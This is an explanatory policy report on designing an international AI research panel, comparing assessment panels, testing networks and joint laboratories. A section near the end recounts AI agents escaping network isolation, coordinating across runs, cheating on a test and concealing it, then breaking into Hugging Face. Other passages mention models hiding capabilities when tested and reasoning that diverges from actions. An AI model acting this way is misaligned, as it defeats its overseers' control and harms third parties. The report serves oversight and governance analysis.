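# Can an international AI research panel work without slowing leading developers or leaking sensitive capabilities?

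## What an international AI research panel is and what it would need

An international AI research panel is a standing body in which scientists from several countries assess, test or carry out research on AI together. Proposals for such a panel borrow from two older scientific bodies. Climate scientists review published findings through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and particle physicists run experiments on shared machines at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Governments have already built some of what researchers proposed. They formed a network of national testing institutes in 2024 and a United Nations scientific panel in 2025.

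The most capable AI models belong to a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, which have commercial and security reasons to keep their newest work private. An international panel would have to ask these companies for access to that work. This makes AI a harder subject for such a panel than climate science, where researchers publish most of what they find, or particle physics, where CERN runs its own accelerator.

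### What a panel can do, and what it can see

People who argue about "a panel" often mean quite different bodies. An assessment panel weighs existing studies and reports to governments, but does no experiments of its own. The UN panel is one of these, since the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confine it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Another group summarises the evidence on the safety of general-purpose AI. The UK government says the group's advisers come from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

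Other bodies test models themselves. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, belongs to a network of such institutes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third round of shared tests, which covered AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. In the half of the exercise that Singapore led, institutes ran two agents through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the agents would leak sensitive information or assist in fraud. Two other models and human annotators graded the agents' behaviour. The grading models disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. This finding is new and useful, though preliminary and from a small dataset, and it came from tests built on public benchmarks. UK AISI (2026) counts the United States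 among the network's ten members, but the United States is not among the nine participants named for this exercise.

The most ambitious kind of panel is a joint laboratory that does new research with its own staff, computing power and access to models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called the AI Safety Project. It also describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced models and spread access to them.

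How much any of these bodies can learn depends on what developers let it see. It needs no special permission to read published work or use publicly available models. The next level is query access, which is permission to send a model inputs and read its outputs. A tester with query access to a model not yet released to the public might ask it a thousand times for help breaking into a bank's computers and count the refusals. She would learn a good deal about the model's behavior but little about what causes it.

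Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. An engineer who steals a copy can run it on rented machines, and the developer cannot switch it off. Developers who publish their weights lose control in much the same way. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes their ability to limit misuse as "almost none".

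Training methods are the know-how for producing a model's weights, including which data to use, in what order, and with what kind of feedback. A stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weights file provides only one model. A method can also be small enough for someone to remember the gist of it after a meeting, which a physical search can't detect.

Inside access means permission to study a model's weights, internal workings or training records. A researcher would need it, for example, to build a lie detector for a model. This involves recording the activity inside the model while it answers and training a second program to spot the pattern that goes with dishonest answers. The United Nations report mentions this technique and adds that outsiders can check it on closed models only if developers grant trusted evaluators deeper access than they have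 now.

The table sets the kinds of work against the kinds of access, with a real or proposed body wherever there is one to name.

| | Published work and released models | Query access to unreleased models | Weights of closed models | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assess evidence** | UN scientific panel (real) | – | – | – |
| **Test models** | Network of national institutes (real) | AI Safety Project (proposed) | – | – |
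| **Do new research** | – | AI Safety Project (proposed) | AI Safety Project (proposed) | Frontier AI Collaborative, if it trains its own models (proposed); CERN with Mistral, for physics only (announced) |

The existing bodies cluster on the left, with one exception in the far corner. The British and American institutes have also run a joint research and testing exercise, but two governments make a very small panel. The exception is a partnership between CERN and the French developer Mistral. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, they signed a statement of intent in October 2026 to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. By building the model together, both organisations presumably learn how it is trained. But a model that identifies particles is very different from the general-purpose systems that worry governments. CERN also had about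 a million terabytes of experimental data to offer in return, and most proposed panels would have much less to offer a developer.

### Why the newest research sits in a few companies

Very few organisations can afford the computing power, data and skilled engineers needed to train a frontier model. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations report, and probably a higher share of frontier models, since "notable" is a looser category. Institutions in the United States made 59 of the notable models, Chinese institutions made 35, and the rest of the world made 13. Computing power was even more lopsided, with 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known clusters located in the United States and 15% in China.

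The concentration is also self-reinforcing because, as the panel's members observe, access to frontier models is becoming important for producing the next generation. A company's researchers can therefore work with tools that university researchers won't have for months, on questions that university researchers may not know exist.

Outsiders have only a partial view. The law requires developers to disclose some information, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, from tests the developers largely design. An international panel would start with the same access as those governments, or less, because it has no legal power of its own to require disclosure.

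### Three demands that pull against each other

Three things would make such a panel work well. Its members should talk freely, since scientists find each other's mistakes by arguing. It should know the newest work, or its advice will concern models that nobody uses any more. And it should protect sensitive work, or developers and governments will stop supplying it. Any two of these are manageable together, but achieving all three is difficult.

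Suppose a developer sends one of its scientists to a closed meeting of the panel. She explains that her company has found a training method that halves the computing power needed to teach a model to write software. The method has a side effect that bothers her. The model's written reasoning, which testers read to monitor the model, no longer matches what the model does. A panel ought to hear this kind of news. But a professor from another country is also at the meeting, and two of the professor's former students work for a rival developer.

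If the professor may speak to anyone he likes, his group repeats the experiment, establishes whether the side effect is real and perhaps finds a fix, but within a few weeks the rival also has the method. If the panel instead swears him to silence, the method is fairly safe, but he can't consult the colleague who would know whether the effect is an artefact, and any warning the panel publishes has to be too vague for outsiders to check. If the company foresees this and doesn't send its scientist, the members can talk freely without risking any secrets, but only about last year's models.

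Sensitive information can leak without espionage. Just knowing that an approach works is useful, and a professor who has heard that it works will stop steering his students away from it.

The conflict barely affects some research, though. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests of dangerous behaviour with query access alone. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a model do, requires weights but may not require the latest and most sensitive ones. Secrets also become less sensitive over time. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. If the panel heard about the new method nine months late, the company would face much less risk, but millions of people would have begun using the model before the panel warned about the side effect.

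### Lead, leaking and slowing

Complaints about international panels tend to conflate two losses, which we can distinguish by asking what happens to a developer's lead. A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. If company A finishes a model in January and company B first matches it in July, A has a six-month lead.

In the rest of this report, leaking means that sensitive information passes through the panel to someone its owner had not agreed to tell, whether by theft or a careless remark. The information may be model weights, a training method or a test result, but it may also have little to do with how to build AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of a joint study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which might require a country to describe its own digital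 infrastructure to a rival.

Two other dangers on their list are easily mistaken for leaks. One is capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more capable. The usual example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, which made models both better behaved and more useful. Spillover can happen even when every result is public and nobody has revealed a secret. The other danger is sabotage, such as a participant planting a backdoor in software the partners are building together.

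Slowing means that a leading developer reaches a given level of capability later than it would have without the panel. Its engineers might spend weeks answering the panel's questions, or it might lend out computing power that it wanted for training. A test that runs alongside work the developer had to do anyway would not slow it. Some harms to a developer also don't count as slowing. If safety researchers left for a joint laboratory, a possibility that Ho and colleagues take seriously, the company's safety work would suffer first, and it might develop its next model as quickly as before. Whether slowing would be bad is a separate question, and some people would welcome it.

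If A starts six months ahead of B and the panel delays only A, by one month, the lead falls to five months. If A loses no time but a leak saves B two months, the lead falls to four. If the panel delays both companies by a month, A has slowed but its lead is still six months. A developer that says a panel would shrink its lead could be predicting either of the first two outcomes. Less paperwork would address the delay, while tighter control of information would address the leak.

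### The positions in the dispute

There are four views on what to build. Some want a joint laboratory, because they think outsiders cannot make advanced AI safe without working on the most advanced models. Others prefer an assessment panel that uses only published evidence and so has few secrets to leak. A third group would keep frontier research inside companies and countries. The Trump administration's refusal to "cede authority over AI to international bodies", reported by the Inquirer, is close to this view. The last group would have rivals cooperate only on selected low-risk subjects, such as the two Bucknall and colleagues suggest, methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared safety protocols.

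Some of the disagreement between these camps is political, and no experiment will resolve it. But a good part of it rests on three questions of fact. The first is what a panel would leak and how many months a rival would gain from it. The second is whether a panel would noticeably slow the leading developers. The third is whether a developer can let outside researchers study a model closely enough to learn something without, in effect, handing the model over.

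## The case for a joint laboratory with access to frontier models

Supporters of a joint laboratory expect companies to do too little safety research if governments leave the work to them. Much of this research is what economists call a public good, because people can benefit from it without paying for it. Suppose a company could find out how to stop models from deceiving their users by spending $50 million. The company would gain $20 million from more trusting customers, while everyone else, including its competitors, would gain $200 million. The research would be worth doing, but the company would lose $30 million on it. If ten governments paid $5 million each, their citizens would gain far more than the governments spent.

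Ho and colleagues make this argument in a footnote, writing that safety "may be underfunded by default". They don't estimate the shortfall, which surely varies. Companies were happy to pay for training on human ratings because it made their models more useful, but they have less reason to pay for research that mainly protects people who will never be their customers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could end with humans losing control of AI altogether, which would be a disaster for both countries, whichever was ahead. They want the United States to work on safety with others as well as on its own.

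Some safety research also costs more than universities can pay. To test whether a safety method works on large models, a researcher has to train large models, ideally once with the method and once without it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the cost of the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $41 million. The computing cluster for such a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run. He compares these costs with the early history of CERN, when the price of particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of individual scientists, then of universities, and eventually of small countries, until physicists had to pool their money. Even with more money, universities would lack access to companies' unreleased models.

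The last argument for a joint laboratory is that governments would be more likely to trust its results. If an American company reported that a Chinese competitor's preferred training method produced deceptive models, officials in Beijing would have good reason to be suspicious. They would find the result harder to dismiss if Chinese scientists had helped to run the experiments. Ho and colleagues want broad membership in the long run for roughly this reason, so that developers and governments around the world recognise the research and act on it. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet run a joint laboratory with access to frontier models.

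### What the AI Safety Project would look like

The AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, would study frontier models without building them. They base it on CERN and on ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. The project would recruit leading researchers in AI and AI safety, including some who don't currently work on safety, and give them engineers, a large amount of computing power and access to advanced models. The researchers would work on measuring dangerous capabilities, training models to behave reliably, and monitoring models once people are using them. Ho and colleagues don't say how many people the project would employ or what it would cost. The project would avoid the expense of developing frontier models from scratch, but retraining one for an experiment could still be very expensive.

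The laboratory would get access to models through agreements with leading developers, any of which could refuse. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which suggests that at least some people at those companies were willing to consider such agreements, but not that the companies would sign them.

Countries differ in how seriously they take the risks of AI, so Ho and colleagues expect the most concerned parties to start the project, naming the American and British governments, frontier developers and civil society groups. They expect more countries to join later. Unlike CERN, the project need not be an intergovernmental body.

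The laboratory's researchers would publish whatever they learned about safety for anyone to use. Member states could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. This division would be difficult to apply because some inventions fit both categories. If the laboratory had developed training on human ratings, for example, it should have published the technique as a safety method, but its members could also have claimed it as an invention to license. Someone would have to decide such cases, probably while several governments and companies lobbied for different answers.

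Ho and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. Developers may not grant enough access because they fear leaks, and the project might draw safety researchers away from developers. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a developer, which would ease the staffing problem. To reassure developers, they suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing research internally.

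Restricting membership weakens the argument from trust, though. If only American and British researchers may study a model, officials in Beijing or Delhi have little more reason to believe the results than if the company had published them itself. The project could admit more countries to its less sensitive work, but their scientists still couldn't check the most important findings. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the most effective way to make advanced AI safer.

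### Proposals to build frontier models together

A laboratory that builds its own frontier models doesn't have to ask companies for theirs. Such proposals are often called "CERN for AI", but they differ so much that Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is unsure whether to keep using the term. Brundage, who also co-wrote the AI Safety Project, lists several choices that would lead to very different outcomes, including whether the joint project would replace private development or exist alongside it.

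*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would ban other large training runs and require cloud-computing companies to block them. The suggested limit is 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would cover any run more than a twentieth as large. Developers of narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could carry on.

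Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they expect safer designs to be less capable at first. In an open market, a company that chose the safer design would lose customers to one that didn't. MAGIC's scientists could instead start with models at the level of GPT-4, try to build something equally capable and provably safe, and stop if they failed. A limit based on computing power would become less useful as developers learned to do more with less, so members would have to lower it over time.

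MAGIC would operate under strict secrecy. Its scientists would work in separate groups at a guarded site, perhaps in Singapore, where the sensitive systems would have no internet connection. Their private lives would be monitored, and they could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Even researchers from member states would see results only after MAGIC had vetted them. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this secrecy. If MAGIC's scientists found a way to get the same performance from a smaller, more understandable model, anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models much more capable. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same institution but also makes it responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere.

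This is a strange way to organise a community of scientists, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a greater variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. They base their confidence that MAGIC could keep secrets partly on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs and had some 130,000 workers at its peak. Belfield draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, because Klaus Fuchs and several others passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

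Belfield himself proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. He compares it with the programme to develop the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost but the United States leads and gets the best access. The partnership would build its computing clusters on American soil and rely on American security agencies to protect them. Allies could raise concerns or withdraw, but the US government would probably make the final decisions. The partnership could offer members query access to its models. If security were good enough, it could also send the models' weights to licensed companies or public bodies in member countries, which would adapt them for local uses.

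Belfield doesn't propose banning private frontier development. If a pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a time. A company that stayed outside could still build smaller models or wait for chips the partnership no longer needed. Belfield ranks this arrangement against purely private and purely national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, though the low ranking on feasibility is hard to dispute.

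*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most concrete of the proposals. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders.

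Companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would develop the models under contract. If technically feasible, the founders would encrypt the weights and each keep a piece, so that no country could take the model for itself. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress, and the author has no plans to pursue it further.

The table compares the AI Safety Project with the three proposals for building models.

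| | Who is in | Who holds the weights | What members may see | Private frontier development elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Project** | US and UK governments, developers and civil society at first; more countries later | Developers, who may grant access by agreement | Published safety results; models only as far as the agreements allow | Continues |
| **MAGIC** | Any country that signs, ideally including the US and China | MAGIC, at a secure facility | Research that has passed vetting | Illegal above a computing limit |
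| **Allied partnership** | US, allies and Western companies; not China | The partnership, in the US; possibly licensed bodies in member countries | Query access, possibly weights | Legal, but short of the newest chips |
| **Intelsat for AGI** | Nine founders; others may join, including China | The founders, each with an encrypted piece | Query access; weights only if the founders agree to release them | Illegal above a computing limit without the project's approval |

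Building models together would avoid the problem of developers refusing to share, but only because governments would take over or restrict what developers do now. That would require much more political will than an access agreement. It also wouldn't do much for the free exchange of ideas, because member governments would share the ownership and some of the control, while a small group of cleared staff did the science. Even if Poland joined the project, a professor in Warsaw might know no more about its best model than any paying customer.

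The supporters also disagree about speed. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to make its models more capable slowly, after showing that the existing level is safe. Forethought would have governments pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. This would put the project far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments, though the author accepts that it would also make AGI arrive sooner. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also outlines a narrower restriction, under which only the joint project could develop the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, while companies could keep developing the rest. The author isn't sure that anyone can separate the two. That doubt seems reasonable, since a model that writes good software is already useful for AI research.

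### What Europe is building

European governments are setting up a joint laboratory, but without access to American frontier models. In 2024 Belfield cited reports that the European Commission was considering a €100 billion, CERN-inspired research programme over five to seven years. The current project is much smaller. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the French presidency values the first phase's resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founders have not said how much of this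 the laboratory will receive in cash.

The seven governments are also considering setting aside 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. Belfield roughly estimates that a developer needed a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model of GPT-4's generation and would need 100,000 for the next. If the European processors are about as fast as H100s, the laboratory would have roughly the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would have less in practice if governments spread the hours across several sites, because the largest experiments need many processors working together.

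A consortium of the participating states will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Its founders want it to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Libnanews doesn't list safety among these subjects, but the laboratory's leaders have yet to choose the first programmes. The founders say they favour open science and also hope that researchers will start companies, but they haven't decided on what terms the laboratory will publish its results, models or weights. Ho and colleagues have proposed an answer to that question. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027 and describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

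A separate European project is more open. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source language model that covers all 24 official languages of the European Union. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Sovereign Compute* that EUROPA will receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. The consortium must follow open-science principles and give the public broad access to its models.

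Neither project needs an American developer's permission, which is an advantage. But the European researchers will mostly learn about models they have built themselves, with less computing power than the leading companies have. Although they may do excellent science this way, they will be poorly placed to warn governments about a danger that first appears in an unreleased model in California.

### How far the comparison with CERN and ITER holds

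CERN is an attractive model because its scientists share so much. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Physicists from rival countries use the same accelerator, argue about the same data and publish together.

CERN's members lose very little by being open. Knowing the mass of a new particle doesn't help a company sell anything or an army win a war. A rival who learned everything about the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, would still need a 27-kilometre tunnel to copy it. CERN did produce one invention of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, and gave it away. But the Web began as a tool for sharing information between scientists, and no member state was relying on CERN for a lead in software.

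Frontier AI is much harder to share. A leading model can be worth billions of dollars to its developer, and the skills that make it good at programming also help it break into other people's computers. Belfield therefore looks to CERN for how to pay for expensive equipment, but not for how to choose partners. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable".

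Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from a different weakness in the comparison, which is that people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, whereas CERN exists for science. Intelsat is a better precedent in this respect because it shows that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. But Intelsat's customers only needed a service. A telephone company could send calls through a satellite without knowing how to build one, much as someone with query access can use a model without seeing its weights. Researchers who need inside access need something closer to the satellite's blueprints, and Intelsat's success is less encouraging for that kind of sharing.

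CERN's staged funding, at least, seems to carry over to AI. CERN's members paid for a series of increasingly powerful accelerators and could decide each time whether to continue. Belfield would fund AI clusters the same way, beginning with a pilot, so that governments could build trust before committing the largest sums.

The ITER reactor shows that a joint project can face long delays even when rivals agree to cooperate. Thirty-five nations are building it, including the United States, China and Russia, and by 2024 it was years behind schedule. Members contribute many of the parts instead of money. Fitting together components from factories on different continents, for a machine that nobody has built before, can easily cause delays.

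An AI laboratory would be easier to set up than ITER in some ways, because its managers could buy standard chips, starting with a few thousand and adding more later. The European laboratory is due to open within about seven months of its launch, although participating countries still have to complete their national procedures. If it opens on time, that will be some evidence that ITER's troubles came more from building a reactor than from having many governments in charge.

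But delay would do much more damage to an AI laboratory. Physicists will still want a working fusion reactor if it arrives ten years late. By Belfield's figures, the computation used to train OpenAI's leading model grew 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, which was trained in 2022. If governments had spent those three years negotiating over a cluster sized for GPT-2, their laboratory would have been useless for frontier research on the day it opened. Belfield's preferred precedent, the F-35 programme, is also notorious for running late and over budget. The AI Safety Project would have less of a problem with delay because it would borrow new models as developers finished them, but the developers would still decide how soon to lend them.

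## The case for a panel that assesses published evidence

Supporters of an assessment panel think it would avoid most of the problems a joint laboratory would face, because it wouldn't need access to anyone's models.

A panel that assesses published evidence has almost nothing secret to leak. An American member might explain a paper on training methods to a Chinese colleague, but she could already have downloaded it in Shanghai. The conversation may help her understand the paper better, and the panel's reports may point her students to results they had overlooked, but neither gives them model weights or unpublished methods.

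The panel also requires very little of developers. They don't have to lend it computing power, let visitors into their offices or build a secure room for inspecting weights. A company might spend a few days commenting on a draft, but its policy staff and one or two safety researchers would probably do that, so it would hardly affect the engineers training the next model.

Because members of an assessment panel share no secrets, rivals can join from the start, including Chinese and American scientists. With the AI Safety Project, they would have to wait. Anyone who doubts the panel's conclusions can look up its sources.

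A panel that assesses only published evidence doesn't know about the newest work. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how many government decisions require information that developers haven't published.

### Borrowing from the climate panel

The model for this kind of body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments nominate scientists, who volunteer their time to assess published research and state how confident they are in each main conclusion. The panel does no research of its own. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications. Other scientists and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve a summary line by line.

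*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) calls this approval the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. Diplomats can use it to soften a sentence they dislike, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it a year later. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He describes the balance between these needs as fragile.

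The climate panel can rely on published research because so much of it comes from people with no commercial stake in the findings. An oil company can't stop a university from measuring the temperature of the Pacific. Public agencies run the satellites and weather stations, and dozens of research groups compare their climate models. Outside researchers can't study an unreleased AI model without the developer's help.

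Research on released models is plentiful but has weaknesses. The United Nations report points out that a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, in which case it won't do as well on similar questions. Many tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do.

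Findings about AI also age quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A careful paper written in early 2025 about the mathematics that AI couldn't do may have been out of date before a journal published it. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because the climate changes much more slowly than AI does.

### The UN panel and its closest relative

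The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years, and SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* (2026) describes it as an intended counterpart to the climate panel. The panel explains in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that its annual reports should inform policy without prescribing it, and that they cover only non-military AI. Excluding military AI keeps some of the most sensitive material out of the panel's work, but also excludes some of what rival governments most want to know about each other.

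The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would enable all countries to engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, so Americans could join despite their government's vote. The panel has two scientists each from the United States and China, and one each from Russia and Iran. This supports the claim that such a panel can include scientists from rival countries, though it is unclear whether the US government will listen to them.

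The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, while the climate panel's full assessments take years. It may have been faster partly because no government had to approve the text. The members had full discretion over the content and aimed for broad consensus, so nobody had to endorse every point. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

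The General Assembly left many of the AI panel's working rules open. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, so they settled for a vague resolution. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary, a meeting of all member states, that decides how to handle conflicts of interest and prepare reports.

The panel also appears to have no published rule on confidential information. This hardly matters while it sticks to public sources. But in September 2026 Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further with its work, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026). If one of those experts offered a panel member an unpublished test result, she would have no published rule on whether she could accept it, show it to the other 39 members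 or mention it in a report.

The UN panel's closest counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers only general-purpose AI and mainly its risks, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as farming, schools and human rights.

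Developers take part in the International AI Safety Report as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear on the list.

The Royal Society, RAND and the Mozilla Foundation also reviewed it. A company that reviews a draft can correct errors about its own models, but it is not obliged to reveal a result that would change the conclusion. The two reports share a chair and draw on much of the same published research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

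### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In September 2026 the UN panel published its first brief on a single event, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is a good test of what an assessment panel can do with a recent, alarming case that began inside a frontier developer.

OpenAI had been training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in closed environments and meant to keep the runs separate. Between May and July, the agents got around the restrictions on internet access, passed messages between runs, cheated on a test and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. No person directed the individual steps. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and around 700 joined the attack.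 According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said in July that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

The table combines Jackson and Ford's timeline with the date of the panel's brief.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access | About 45 before |
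| 27 June | Another team finds evidence of the activity after an automated warning | 14 before |
| 5 July | An outage on the message board triggers a security response | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| About 18 July | OpenAI works out what is happening | About 7 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 after |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 72 after |

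The panel took less than four weeks once the main reports were out. Most of the delay came earlier, when people outside OpenAI had only the short accounts the two companies had released. A faster panel could have saved at most 26 days, unless it had worked from those accounts.

That would have been risky. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, later wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" when they obtained a much fuller dataset near the end of their work. A brief published in early August would have missed whatever changed their minds.

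Most of what the panel knew about the agents came from OpenAI or from three researchers whom OpenAI had invited in. Their visit lasted six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its own systems, but it couldn't know how OpenAI had trained the agents. The researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the panel had to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks before that. The panel also couldn't question the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. Even the researchers had no access to it, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

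These gaps matter most for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. The panel warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions. The panel had to support this causal claim partly with research on other models. METR, the non-profit testing organisation that employs two of the three investigators, wants outside experts in such cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They might then find out whether the cheating began after a particular stage of training. The panel, relying on public reports, could at best show that training was a plausible cause.

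The brief is still useful. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026), the panel distinguishes between a system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge and a capable system that pursues a goal its user doesn't share. Making a system more competent can often reduce its mistakes, but it can also make a conflicting goal more dangerous. This distinction is useful to a minister who has heard that AI's problems will disappear as models improve. The panel also identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response to warnings, and reviews how aviation and nuclear power deal with similar risks. It doesn't estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control or make recommendations.

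It is harder to tell whether the brief changed anything. On the day it came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, but their diplomats had probably agreed most of the wording before they could read the panel's findings.

### When late evidence is good enough

Critics of assessment panels worry about selective publication as well as delay. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a new model and publishes the seven that went well. A panel can read those seven reports carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because it doesn't know about the other three. If a climate laboratory did this, other laboratories could expose it by taking the same measurements, but outsiders can't repeat a test on an AI model they don't have.

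The preliminary report already shows signs of this problem. Tech Policy Press objects that the report's claims about AI capabilities rest on evidence that developers produced. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026) gives an example. For its claims about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, the report cites two Anthropic pages and a blog post by a participant in an Anthropic partner programme. The blogger complains that the panel cited nothing later than the launch on 7 April, almost three months before its report came out. The post's tone is hostile, and a company's claims about its own product can be true. But a panel whose main asset is its independence should at least tell readers when it is relying on the company that sells the product.

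Defenders can reply that none of this matters much for many government decisions. The panel reports that American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A labour minister who wants to know why has to study wages, contracts and hiring practices, and OpenAI's unreleased models won't help her. The same goes for a health minister interested in the AI systems that have helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A care network that could treat the patients afterwards made the difference there.

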